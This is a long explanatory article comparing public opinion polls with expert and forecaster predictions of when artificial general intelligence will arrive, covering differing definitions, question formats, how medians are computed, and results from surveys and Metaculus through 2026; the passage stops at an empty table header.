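# When the public expects artificial general intelligence, compared with expert forecasts

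## What are people asked to forecast, and what does a median answer mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, but researchers have collected forecasts of when it will arrive for decades. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list updated until 2024, covers 20 surveys, the earliest from 1972. Most of the participants worked in AI or a related field. Surveys of the public are more recent. At the start of 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh put the same question to AI researchers, roboticists and several hundred readers of a news site. Pollsters in the United States, Britain, Sweden and elsewhere have since asked ordinary adults when, or whether, machines will match people.

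People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. They usually summarize a group's timelines with the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Published medians for the general public range from "two years" to "never". Some of that gap is real disagreement, but much of it comes from what the pollsters asked and how they counted the answers.

### Four thresholds

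AGI is the least precisely defined of the terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats it as a family of related concepts. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves open what counts as valuable and how much is "most". *A Definition of AGI* compares machines with the mental range of a well-educated adult and scores them on ten abilities, including memory and reasoning.

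The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts, practised forecasters and members of the public. It defines AGI much more strictly, as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

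Other pollsters give no definition. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that the Sentience Institute asked American adults about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence without explaining any of the three, because it wanted to record what the words meant to people. Two respondents who both said "five years" may therefore have had quite different systems in mind.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the survey researchers' own term, and it should be tidier. It isn't, quite. AI Impacts notes that the letters sometimes stand for "human-level" instead, and the threshold moves from one survey to the next:

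- Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, took over a wording from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.
- GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, required machines to beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, including the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask.
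- *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, put a number on "almost all" (over 90% of tasks) and made the comparison with the median person paid to do each task.
- Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used the hardest wording: machines working without human help must outdo people at every task, and cost less.

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues, who asked about it alongside HLMI, told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a job counts as automatable even if no employer ever buys the machine. Sarma and colleagues describe the question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the instruction was meant to rule out. They are still right that the first system with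 a given ability, its everyday use, and a visible effect on jobs or productivity may come years apart, so an engineer and an economist can give very different dates without contradicting each other.

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far beyond the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Pollsters have used the word for much less capable AI. YouGov's *But not too intelligent*, a British poll from December 2023, applied it to an AI more intelligent than the average human.

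Nursing shows how much these thresholds differ. Suppose a system could read charts, plan care, notice a patient getting worse and talk to worried families, all better than nearly any nurse, but had no hands. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out occupations that are mainly physical, so AGI could arrive under that definition while hospitals still relied on human nurses. The same system would not meet Grace's definition of HLMI, which includes physical tasks such as inserting a drip. Whether it would meet GovAI's threshold of "almost all tasks" depends on how much of the economy's work needs hands.

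If the system had a robot body that did the whole job well but cost twice a nurse's wage, it would meet Walsh's standard, which ignores price, but not Grace's. Once the robot cost less than the wage, nursing would count as fully automatable under Grace's standard, even if patients refused the robot and no hospital bought one. The machine still wouldn't have to be superintelligent, because it could be an excellent nurse without being good at other work, such as physics.

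### Five ways to ask

Having chosen a threshold, a pollster has to choose a form for the answer. Five are in common use.

GovAI asked its respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within 10, 20 and 50 years. This format lets people express doubt, and a sceptic can answer zero each time. The answers don't include a date, so the analyst has to derive one. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each researcher's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average probability reached 50%.

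That year can differ from the typical researcher's own date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2045 becomes the group's year, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then. The curve also assumes that HLMI will arrive eventually, because a gamma distribution always climbs towards 100%, so "never" is treated as "very late".

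Some questions fix the probability and ask the respondent for the year. Walsh asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and offered as answers six years ranging from 2025 to 2100, "after 2100" and "never". The gap between a person's 10% and 90% years shows how unsure they are, which a single date can't. A respondent's 50% year is the date by which they think HLMI is as likely as not, so quoting it as the year AGI "will" arrive overstates their answer.

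The two probability formats should in principle give the same result, but asking about fixed years tends to produce later forecasts, so Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher to one format. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so any sizeable gap between their forecasts is probably due to the wording. The team didn't know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

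The AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), which the Sentience Institute runs among US adults, asks for an open number of years. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), respondents guessed how many years away a given kind of AI was by entering a number or choosing "already" or "never". People can answer this without thinking about percentages. But there was no "not sure" option, so people with no view had to give one, and the answers don't show how confident they were. AI Impacts points out that it is also unclear what people mean by a bare date. Some may be giving the year by which they think there is a 50% chance the AI will exist, and others the most likely year.

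Small details of data entry also matter in this format. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that in the 2021 question on sentient AI, people typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already". In 2023 the codes were reversed. A respondent who misread the instruction and swapped the codes would have been recorded as answering "already" when they meant "never", or the reverse.

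**Time bands with a "never" option.** *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) first asked Swedes whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who said yes then picked one of six periods, from less than a year to more than 20 years. This format identifies people who don't expect this to happen, but it measures timing imprecisely, since "more than 20 years" covers both a person who means 21 and a person who means 300. Walsh made a similar complaint about a 2016 poll in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni gave his colleagues only four choices for superintelligence: within 10 years, 10 to 25, more than 25, and never. Some reports also present their results as a band. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) summarised British expectations of AGI with a single decade.

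**"Will it ever, or is it already?"** The polling company YouGov has asked a question in this format twice a year since 2021. Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026) reproduces the options: most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, they will be able to in the future, they never will, none of these, or don't know. Because the wording stays the same, the series is useful for tracking whether belief is spreading. It can't give a timeline, since someone who expects the event next spring and someone who expects it in 2300 would choose the same answer. The phrase "most robots" also leaves no obvious answer for someone who thinks chatbots are already more intelligent than people but warehouse robots aren't. YouGov (2023) instead asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people "eventually", which still leaves the date open.

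Most polls about AI don't ask people to forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about their feelings towards AI, their trust in it, regulation and jobs, none of which gives an arrival date. More usefully, it also asked them to compare AI with professionals at tasks such as translating and performing surgery, both now and in ten years. The answers show which jobs people think AI will be able to do in a decade, but not when they expect a machine that can do everything. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* compared AI's thinking with that of toddlers and professors, but only in the present.

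Questions about speed are probably the easiest to misread as forecasts. The AIMS survey asked whether AI development was too fast, but answering "too fast" doesn't show that someone expects AGI soon. A person can be alarmed by faked videos or layoffs and think that human-level machines are a fantasy, while someone who expects them within five years might be delighted.

### The middle answer, with and without "never"

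Suppose five people say when they expect AGI, and their answers are 3 years, 5 years, 10 years, 40 years and "never". If "never" counts as the latest answer, the median, or middle answer, is 10 years.

Leaving out the person who said "never" leaves four answers. Their median is 7.5 years, halfway between the middle two, 5 and 10. This is a conditional median, the middle date among those who think the event will happen at all. The group now appears to expect AGI two and a half years sooner, even though nobody has changed their mind.

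The gap widens with more sceptics. If five people say "never" and the same four believers give the same four dates, the median of all nine answers is "never", while the conditional median is still 7.5 years. A headline could correctly report either median.

The conditional median can also get later when a group becomes more open to AGI. If the lone sceptic in the original five switches from "never" to 40 years, the conditional median rises from 7.5 years to 10, because it now includes a late date. When a conditional median shifts between two polls, it's worth checking whether the share of "never" answers shifted too.

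Survey teams treat "never" answers differently. The AIMS medians exclude people who said "never". On the survey's question about sentient AI, Pauketat and colleagues also counted "already" as zero years, so the calculation included one extreme but not the other. Fors Connolly and colleagues kept "never" in the base for their percentages. They argue that "never" is a genuine view about time and shouldn't be treated as a missing answer, and that figures based only on people who expect a development would mislead when some developments have many more believers than others. Their approach seems better for describing a whole public. A median that excludes "never" is fine for describing believers, provided the share of disbelievers appears next to it.

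LEAP panellists first give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year they expect this if it happens. A forecaster who answers 60%, with 2050 as the median year, is giving only a 30% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 60%), though quoting "2050" alone would make it sound like an even chance.

### Who answers

A few thousand people can represent a country only if they resemble its population, and the cleanest way to get such a sample is to choose people at random. The Swedish team invited 4,046 randomly selected adults, and 1,026 replied, some of them on paper. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) used Ipsos's American panel, which recruits by drawing telephone numbers and home addresses at random. Many other polls rely on opt-in panels, whose members have volunteered to take surveys, and the pollster selects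 a group with about the right mix of ages, incomes and so on. Weighting then corrects the remaining mismatches. If young adults make up 20% of the sample but 25% of the population, each of their answers counts 1.25 times, and the pollster repeats the adjustment for sex, education and other traits until the sample matches the census on all of them. Weighting can't correct for differences nobody measured. People who answer online surveys for fun may well know more about chatbots than neighbours of the same age and schooling, which would bias a poll about AI. Walsh's news readers weren't a representative sample, because they had clicked on an article about a poker-playing computer and 85% of them had a degree.

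"Expert" needs as much care as "public" because it covers at least three groups. The largest surveys are of published AI researchers. Grace and colleagues got responses from 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues the year before, but warn that these experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting. AI Impacts suspects that people who work directly on AGI lean towards early dates, since optimists are more likely to choose that work. Walsh deliberately surveyed AI and robotics researchers outside that group.

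Superforecasters are people of any profession with a record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. They know how to handle probabilities, but they earned their records on questions that were settled fairly quickly. Sarma and colleagues doubt that short-term accuracy carries over to an event with no precedent.

Specialists in AI forecasting study the timing of AGI itself and often build models of it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, for instance, projected when affordable computing power would match estimates of what the human brain does. The assumptions in such models are explicit, so others can challenge them, unlike those behind a survey answer. But Sarma and colleagues find that few outsiders have tested the influential models, and the field has hardly any forecasts with known outcomes to check them against.

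LEAP's "experts" include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so they don't fit neatly into any of these groups. The panel's expert median therefore comes from a different population than the median of a survey of AI researchers.

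## When do AI researchers and forecasters expect AGI?

In 2026, groups with some claim to expertise gave dates ranging from 2027 to 2050 for AGI or something close to it. All the groups whose forecasts go back to the start of the decade have since moved their dates earlier. The range is wide partly because the groups aren't all forecasting the same thing.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The median answers gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to carry out most human professions by around 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Walsh later used the same threshold.

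AI Impacts has since surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ* on the survey, the questions have stayed almost identical, which makes the rounds a good record of how the field's expectations have changed. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter threshold than Müller and Bostrom's.

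In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 researchers was almost the same, with a 50% chance by 2060. By October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, the 50% year had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, and Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance by 2027.

The results of the 2024 round were still "coming soon" in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. The 2047 figure is therefore more than three years old and may well be out of date. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that the same researchers would probably have given earlier dates by 2025.

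AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team contacted about 18,500 authors and offered each $50. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid disproportionately attracting people worried about AI. About 15% answered. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part and tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a higher response rate would probably have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

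The 2047 figure is also less exact than it looks. Only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the HLMI question. Another 774 answered a question about the full automation of labour, and their 50% year was 2116. Individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away. The 2047 date also depends on how the analysts fitted and combined the answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

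### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast, and anyone can join. The Decoder, an AI news site, says Metaculus scores users on accuracy, which encourages them to revise old predictions when something changes. About 1,900 users have predicted when someone will announce the first general AI system.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a general AI system to meet four conditions, according to Longterm Wiki. The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and have general robotic abilities. It must also score highly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

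80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too loose. A system that could do any office job would fail if it couldn't control a robot, but a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to see a long project through or come up with a new scientific idea. The Metaculus date is best read as a forecast of when a versatile machine with a body will exist, whether or not it can replace many workers.

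In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 50 years away, or roughly 2070. By February 2025 it was April 2030. A copy of the question page on Longterm Wiki shows that by February 2026 the median had moved three years later, to April 2033. Later in 2026, but before November, it moved earlier again, to 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. Because the median moves this much, comparisons between the public and Metaculus need to state the month of the Metaculus forecast.

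An easier question on the site is about the first "weakly general" system. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. No such system had been recognised on the site by the end of that month, and the median in the later 2026 reading was 3 September 2027.

Metaculus's median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But the robotics requirement for general AI is probably part of the reason, since an AI could be far better than people at thinking and still lack the required physical skills.

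The researchers in the 2023 survey expected slower progress. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Forecasts from 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on the most extreme risks to humanity, asked attendees for the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Of these attendees, 48 also gave a year for a 25% chance, and the median of their answers was 2030.

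The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. As in the AI Impacts survey, the automation only had to be feasible. Some attendees said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on a computer.

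The AI Futures Project, a research group that builds models of AI progress, forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their scenario about superhuman AI, *AI 2027*, after the year they considered most likely. Their median forecasts were somewhat later. AGI can't arrive much earlier than 2027 but could easily arrive decades later, which can pull the median past the most likely year.

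One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, went much further on 10 November. They concentrated on two later milestones:

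- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the update's authors now expect this in 2027. In August, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The authors give this a 35–65% chance before 2028.

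The first milestone falls short of AGI under most definitions. An AI company could automate all its research while accountants, teachers and nurses kept working as before. The second is much closer to what most surveys mean by AGI, but it covers only white-collar work, while most of those surveys also include physical jobs.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

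They then used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. In one, they kept their existing model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's figure, which left a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler methods extended recent trends along a line or a curve, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Much of the evidence is about one company, and METR's own range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also published in a hurry and said there might be modelling errors, although they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments or companies did, the milestones could come later even if the technical forecast was right.

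Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

### Why there is no single expert median

Changing the definition can move a forecast date by years or decades, even when the same people answer. The later 2026 medians on Metaculus for weakly general and general AI are three years apart. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the gap between HLMI and full automation of labour was 69 years. Definitions can also differ under the same label. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI among participants in a 2025 forecasting survey, but their version of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, not physical ones.

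Forecasts can depend just as much on who answers. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the same four-part definition as Metaculus. In 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety used that definition and gave about a 28% chance by 2030, nearly the same probability for a date 18 years earlier.

ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains part of the difference, since Samotsvety itself gave later dates in 2022. Samotsvety's members had also followed AI much more closely than the other superforecasters. 80,000 Hours considers this both a strength and a weakness, since the group was selected for its interest in AI.

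The summit survey has the same problem, because few people who think AGI is a century away spend a career on its dangers. The problem is even more obvious with leaders of AI companies, who in January 2025 were talking about AGI in two to five years. They have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. Inviting every author at a set of conferences to take a survey avoids most of this bias, which is the best argument for giving the 2047 figure some weight despite its age.

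Most of those authors, however, hadn't given the question much thought. The survey took about 15 minutes to complete, and only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) makes the same criticism of experts in general and gives it as a reason for building its own forecast.

Some of the survey answers support their point. The median respondent in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. That is hard to reconcile with a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 that machines can do every task, including AI research.

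Still, the specialists' forecasts have been unstable despite their long study of the subject, as the November update showed. Superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general, underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Between 2020 and 2026, the groups' forecasts moved by very different amounts. The Metaculus median for general AI moved about 40 years earlier. The AI researchers' date moved 13 years earlier, all of it between 2022 and 2023, and no published survey round has recorded a later change. The AI Futures Project and Sentinel have shorter records, and their largest recent moves were a few years, though a shift from 2031 to 2028 cuts the remaining wait by more than half.

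FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked forecasters who had published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone, when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most brought their dates forward between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several pushed their dates back and only one brought theirs forward. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast brought it forward.

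A fair comparison with the public therefore needs an expert forecast made at about the same time and with a similar threshold. For polls from 2017 and 2018, the closest match is the date of 2061 that researchers gave in 2016. For polls taken soon after ChatGPT appeared, the matching expert date is 2047. For 2026 there are several candidates, including the LEAP panel's conditional medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The AI Futures Project's date for automated AI research is a poor match for almost any public poll, because pollsters usually ask about machines that can do what people can do in general.

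| Group | Date asked | What has to arrive | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of experts (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–13 | Machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| Published AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Metaculus users | 2020 | General AI: four tests, including robotics | About 2070 |
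| 738 published AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI, same wording as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2,778 published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI, same wording as 2016 | 2047 |
| About 1,500 Metaculus users | February 2025 | General AI: four tests, including robotics | April 2030 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that could automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | February 2026 | General AI: four tests, including robotics | April 2033 |
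| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | Second half of 2026, before November | General AI: four tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
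| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel (Croxton) | Reported November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

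## What did the public expect before ChatGPT?

Two studies, from 2017 and 2018, compared lay people's forecasts with those of AI researchers. In both, lay people expected machines to match human abilities decades earlier than researchers did. Lay people gave a 50% chance of this by 2039 in the first study and by 2026 in the second, while researchers gave the same chance by around 2061. Walsh asked everyone the same question, but his lay respondents were not typical of the public. GovAI's sample was much more representative of the population, but its respondents and the researchers had answered different questions.

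### Readers of a news site

Walsh ran his survey between 20 January and 5 February 2017. His AI experts were 200 authors from two selective AI conferences. His robotics experts were 101 people who had published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of the field's professional society. The lay group were 548 readers of The Conversation, a site that publishes news and comment from universities. About a third of these readers lived in Australia and slightly fewer in the United States, and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more.

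The questionnaire had eight questions. In the first seven, respondents saw 70 occupations, ten at a time, and chose the ones they thought automation put at risk in the next two decades. In the last, they estimated when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a computer being able to do most human professions, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Chance of HLMI | AI experts, median | Robotics experts, median | Readers, median |
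|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The median of 2061 is an estimate, because the answer options jumped from 2050 to 2075. Walsh calculated each median by interpolation, drawing a straight line between the two nearest options. Suppose 39% of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 64% chose 2075 or earlier. The line between those points rises one percentage point a year, so it reaches 50% in 2061.

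The 90% answers are further apart than the 50% answers. The typical reader gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2060, while the typical AI expert gave it a 50% chance by 2061. But the last dated option was 2100, so the experts' 90% medians, 2109 and 2118, fall in the open-ended range "after 2100". Walsh doesn't explain how he chose exact years within that range. It's safer to read both medians only as later than 2100, which still puts them at least 40 years after the readers' median.

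The readers' answers about jobs point the same way. On average they put 36.5 of the 70 occupations at risk, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts and 29.0 for the robotics experts. The widest disagreement, Walsh found, was about economists: 39% of the readers thought machines were likely to take over that job within two decades, but only 12% of the experts did. People who gave later dates for HLMI also tended to put fewer occupations at risk. That is some reassurance that respondents weren't just ticking any old year at the end of a long questionnaire. (It isn't clear how many readers the results cover. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* points out that the table on occupations lists 473 of them, not 548, with no explanation.)

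These readers represent the public poorly, partly because so many had degrees. They also found the survey through the article about a poker-playing computer, in which Walsh wrote that taxi drivers, truck drivers and radiographers were under threat. They had presumably just read this when they gave their dates, and it may have made early dates seem more plausible.

The lay readers' 2039 in 2017 was also close to the date from a different set of experts, the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, whose median for a 50% chance was 2040. But 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on AGI. Walsh suspected that this had made the median earlier, and his own experts did give later dates.

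### Two thousand Americans

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey of American adults that YouGov ran for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) from 6 to 14 June 2018. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept a sample of 2,000 that matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers, partly by how they had voted in 2016.

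Respondents estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 10, 20 and 50 years. HLMI meant machines that beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, except those legally or culturally reserved for people, such as serving on a jury.

| Group | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 adults, median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| All 2,000 adults, middle half of answers | 30–70% | 50–88% | 70–97% |
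| 1,805 without a computing or engineering degree, median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| 195 with a computing or engineering degree, median | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| 2017 pilot survey, median | 44% | 62% | 83% |

The three columns correspond to 2028, 2038 and 2068 for the 2018 survey, and to 2027, 2037 and 2067 for the pilot, which took place a year earlier.

The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed about the first decade. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* groups the answers into seven bands, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%". For 2028, 39% of respondents put the chance of HLMI at 60% or more, 20% put it between 40% and 60%, and 27% put it below 40%. Another 13% said they didn't know. Respondents agreed much more about the long run. For 2068, 41% put the chance above 95% and only 7% put it below 40%.

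The 54% figure for 2028 is partly an artefact of how the analysts handled "don't know" answers. They scored each band at its midpoint, so an answer of 40–60% counted as 50% and an answer of 60–80% counted as 70%. The Center for the Governance of AI explains that they replaced each "don't know" with the average of all the answers, which was 54%. The median of the 2,000 responses fell among these replaced answers. Without them, the median is in the 40–60% band. "About an even chance within ten years" is therefore a fairer summary than "54%", though some people who chose the middle band may have meant only that they had no idea.

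Other answers in the same survey are another reason to be cautious about the exact percentages. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about global risks, respondents gave, on average, a 49% chance that weapons of mass destruction would be used within ten years in a way that significantly harmed at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents may tend to give high probabilities in general, which may partly explain their forecasts of HLMI.

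People with a computing or engineering degree thought HLMI was somewhat less likely. On average, they gave it a 48% chance of arriving by 2028, compared with 55% for everyone else, and a 69% chance by 2068, compared with 81%. Only 195 people were in this group, so the exact figures are imprecise, but they suggest that technical training went with more doubt about HLMI, especially over the longer period.

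GovAI calls the public's forecasts more "optimistic" than the experts' because the public expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. But in the same survey, 34% of respondents expected it to be harmful to humanity and about 27% expected it to be good, so many of those who expected it soon were probably not looking forward to it.

### How three probabilities become one date

GovAI estimated a year from the answers, because the survey didn't ask respondents to name one. It used the method that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had applied to the researchers' 2016 answers.

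On a graph of the chance of HLMI over time, each respondent's answers are three points, and the analysts drew a gamma curve as close to them as possible. Two numbers determine the curve:

- **Scale** stretches the curve sideways. Doubling the scale doubles the time it takes to reach any given probability.
- **Shape** controls when the probability builds up. With a shape below 1, HLMI is most likely to arrive in the first year and a little less likely in each later year. With a shape above 1, the yearly chance starts low, rises to a peak and then falls.

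For each person, a computer searches for the shape and scale that give the smallest total error, which is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the person's three answers. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The average of the American public's curves reached 50% in 2026.

The median answers show roughly how this works. A gamma curve with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 37 years fits them closely. With that shape, the chance of HLMI within *t* years is erf(√(*t*/37)), where erf is the error function, a standard statistical function that rises from 0 towards 1. For ten years, √(10/37) is about 0.52, and erf(0.52) is about 0.54, or 54%. The formula gives 70% for 20 years and 90% for 50 years, compared with median answers of 70% and 88%. The curve crosses 50% after about 8.4 years, or in 2026, counting from 2018.

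This curve fits the three medians. The paper's averaged curve combines the curves of individual respondents, so the two may not agree closely.

The survey is much stronger evidence that Americans gave HLMI about an even chance of arriving within a decade than it is for the year 2026. The earliest date respondents were asked about was 2028, so any earlier estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The example curve implies an 18% chance that HLMI would arrive within a year of the survey. If the probability instead rose in a straight line from zero to 54% over the ten years, it would pass 50% after 9.3 years, in 2027. If the ten-year probability is about 50%, as it is when "don't know" answers are excluded, the date is 2028.

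### Can definitions explain the gap?

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061, 35 years later than the public's date. But their target was harder, since machines had to do every task more cheaply than human workers. The public's version required only "almost all" tasks and set no limit on cost, so some gap would be reasonable even if the two groups had identical views about AI.

GovAI doubts that definitions explain the gap, because the gap seemed too large and a pilot survey using the researchers' definition had found similar results.

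The size of the gap is weak evidence, because wording can shift forecasts by more than 35 years. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers' 50% date for full automation of labour was 77 years later than their 50% date for HLMI, although the two questions were logically similar. So a looser definition could in principle shift the public's forecast by 35 years.

The pilot can't show what the public would have said about the researchers' stricter definition either. GovAI ran it on 13 and 14 July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Zhang, interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also said that the pilot had used the researchers' definition, but the wording GovAI printed is different. It describes "human-level AI" as computer systems that can operate with the intelligence of an average human being and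 complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average human can. A machine would only have to equal people, not beat them, and the wording doesn't specify how many tasks it must do or mention cost. This is looser than the 2018 definition, which was already looser than the researchers'.

The pilot results suggest that respondents may not have paid close attention to the threshold. The pilot used the loosest definition, which should have produced the highest probabilities if people were reading carefully. Its probabilities were instead lower, at 44% for ten years compared with 54% in 2018. This evidence is weak, though, because the pilot had different respondents and took place a year earlier.

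Comparisons that keep the definition the same, or nearly so, are more useful. In Walsh's, the readers' date was still 22 years earlier than the AI experts'. Another comparison became possible in late 2019, when Zhang, Dafoe and several colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers using a definition much like the one Zhang and Dafoe had given the public. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the researchers' 50% date was 2060, almost exactly the date researchers had given for the harder target in 2016.

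| | Around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
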